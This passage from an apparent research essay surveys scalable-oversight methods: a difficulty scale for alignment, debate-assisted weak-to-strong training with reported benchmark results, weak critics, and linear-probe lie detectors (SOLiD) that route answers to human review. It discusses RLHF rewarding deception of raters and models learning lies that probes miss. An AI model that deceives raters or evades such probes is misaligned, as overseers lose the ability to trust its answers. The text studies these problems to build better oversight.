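Generalization-based elicitation has no level of its own on Martin's scale, partly because he wrote before OpenAI published its weak-to-strong experiments. From level 4 upward, he assumes that a strategically aware model with perfect scores from human raters has probably become a human simulator, so human feedback alone is no longer enough to find the truth. A world in which truth is salient, debate fails and nobody can read the model would therefore belong somewhere around level 2 or 3. It would count as easy on the scale, although developers would have no good way to find that out.

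The order of the levels is also disputed. Martin concedes that interpretability might be easier to develop than scalable oversight. In a comment, Wentworth disagrees with the order of the first few techniques. He argues that RLHF directly selects for deceiving the rater, so plain prompting might succeed in worlds where RLHF fails. Martin replies that this is true in hard worlds, but that RLHF does better than prompting in easy ones.

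That exchange is evidence that techniques don't simply add up along one scale. Martin himself warns that a technique that isn't good enough can hide bad behavior while making a model more useful. Elicitation carries a similar risk, since training on weak labels may make a model more persuasive but no more honest if truth isn't salient. The scale still helps compare how much effort different worlds would require, but a developer choosing between approaches needs to know which conditions fail.

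### Debates as a source of labels

Combining the approaches would test more directly whether they complement each other. Leike suggests several combinations, including one in which people could judge a limited number of debates and developers could train a strong model to extend those judgments to new debates.

An early experiment of this kind, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), used debate to improve the weak labels. Two models argued over whether an answer to a science question was right. A weak model read their final arguments and labelled the answer, and a strong student trained on the labels.

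Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong model as the debater too. Their method has four steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. Four copies of a smaller model, Qwen-7B, train on correct labels with debate transcripts attached. Each copy gets transcripts from a different set of debates.
3. The four small models label new questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
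4. Qwen-14B trains on the averaged labels.

The results on four datasets were:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model, plain weak labels | Large model, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling | PGR, plain → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44.1% → 76.5% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51.3% → 69.2% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30.4% → 56.5% |
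| AnthropicHH (chatbot replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35.0% → 70.0% |

The increases in PGR look large because the gaps were small. Debate improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On the chatbot replies, even the ceiling accuracy was barely better than chance, so the doubled PGR means almost nothing.

Much of the improvement also came from using several debates. PGR on SciQ rose only from 44.1% with plain weak labels to 50.0% with one small model and one set of debates. Four small models reached 52.9% when they shared the same transcripts and 76.5% when they had different ones. Replacing debate with a single adviser that was wrong half the time gave 44.1%, the same as plain weak labels. Longer debates didn't help, apparently because the models had trouble following long transcripts.

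A difference in training may explain why Carro and colleagues found instead that small models tended to become less accurate after reading a debate. Lang and colleagues trained their small models on transcripts with correct answers, so the models could learn which arguments to trust. Developers could do the same only on questions they can already answer. The student in that experiment was also only twice the size of its teacher, so the result offers little evidence about judges far less capable than the models they judge.

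Errors by the judge may be a serious problem for this kind of training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyzes learning from debate mathematically and finds that it is brittle, because the learner's accuracy may suffer disproportionately if the verifier isn't fully reliable. It also finds that, for learning, debaters who oppose each other can work less well than debaters who cooperate. Leike's idea of training a strong model to generalize from human verdicts might help with random errors, but it would tend to preserve errors that the judges share.

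A weak supervisor may not need to give verdicts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model only comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The researchers then filter out poor comments and train the strong model to behave as it did with the good ones. Scores on tests of instruction-following and difficult science questions rose during training. The supervisor can be much less capable than the model because it can give a useful hint without knowing the answer. The strong model still has to know how to use the hint, so the method draws on its latent knowledge, as elicitation does.

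### Lie detectors that decide which answers to check

Interpretability can also improve labels by showing which answers need expensive human review. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Researchers train a linear probe on examples of lies and honest answers, then apply it to the responses that will be used to train a reward model. A reliable but expensive labeller reviews each response the probe flags, and a cheap labeller handles the rest.

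The study simulates both labellers. The cheap one favours convincing lies, so an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons, while a flagged lie wins only 12%. If the probe misses many lies, the reward model learns to score lies that the probe can't detect above the truth, and the model trained on it learns to tell them.

With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This form of oversight therefore didn't become less effective as models got larger, at least on the test data. The trend isn't entirely due to the probe, because larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began.

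One version of SOLiD stops using the expensive labeller once the probe is ready and penalizes every flagged response. It did about as well as the original, with 10–20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. This is encouraging for cases where features are legible but ordinary feedback rewards saying what people believe. Developers could then use what they read inside the model to reward honesty, even if truth wasn't salient beforehand.

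The method depends on a probe that suits the data. A probe trained on a different dataset and applied to the activations of Qwen models wrongly flagged more than 30% of honest answers at a setting that caught 90% of lies. A probe trained on other models' answers did even worse on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, flagging more than half of the honest ones at its strictest settings. The lies were also easy to detect, since a reader could recognize them from the conversation.

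For questions that nobody can check, developers have no labelled lies to train or test a probe on. They would have to take examples from subjects that people can judge, perhaps difficult ones such as cryptography, and rely on the probe to generalize. Interpretability then faces much the same uncertainty about generalization as elicitation does.
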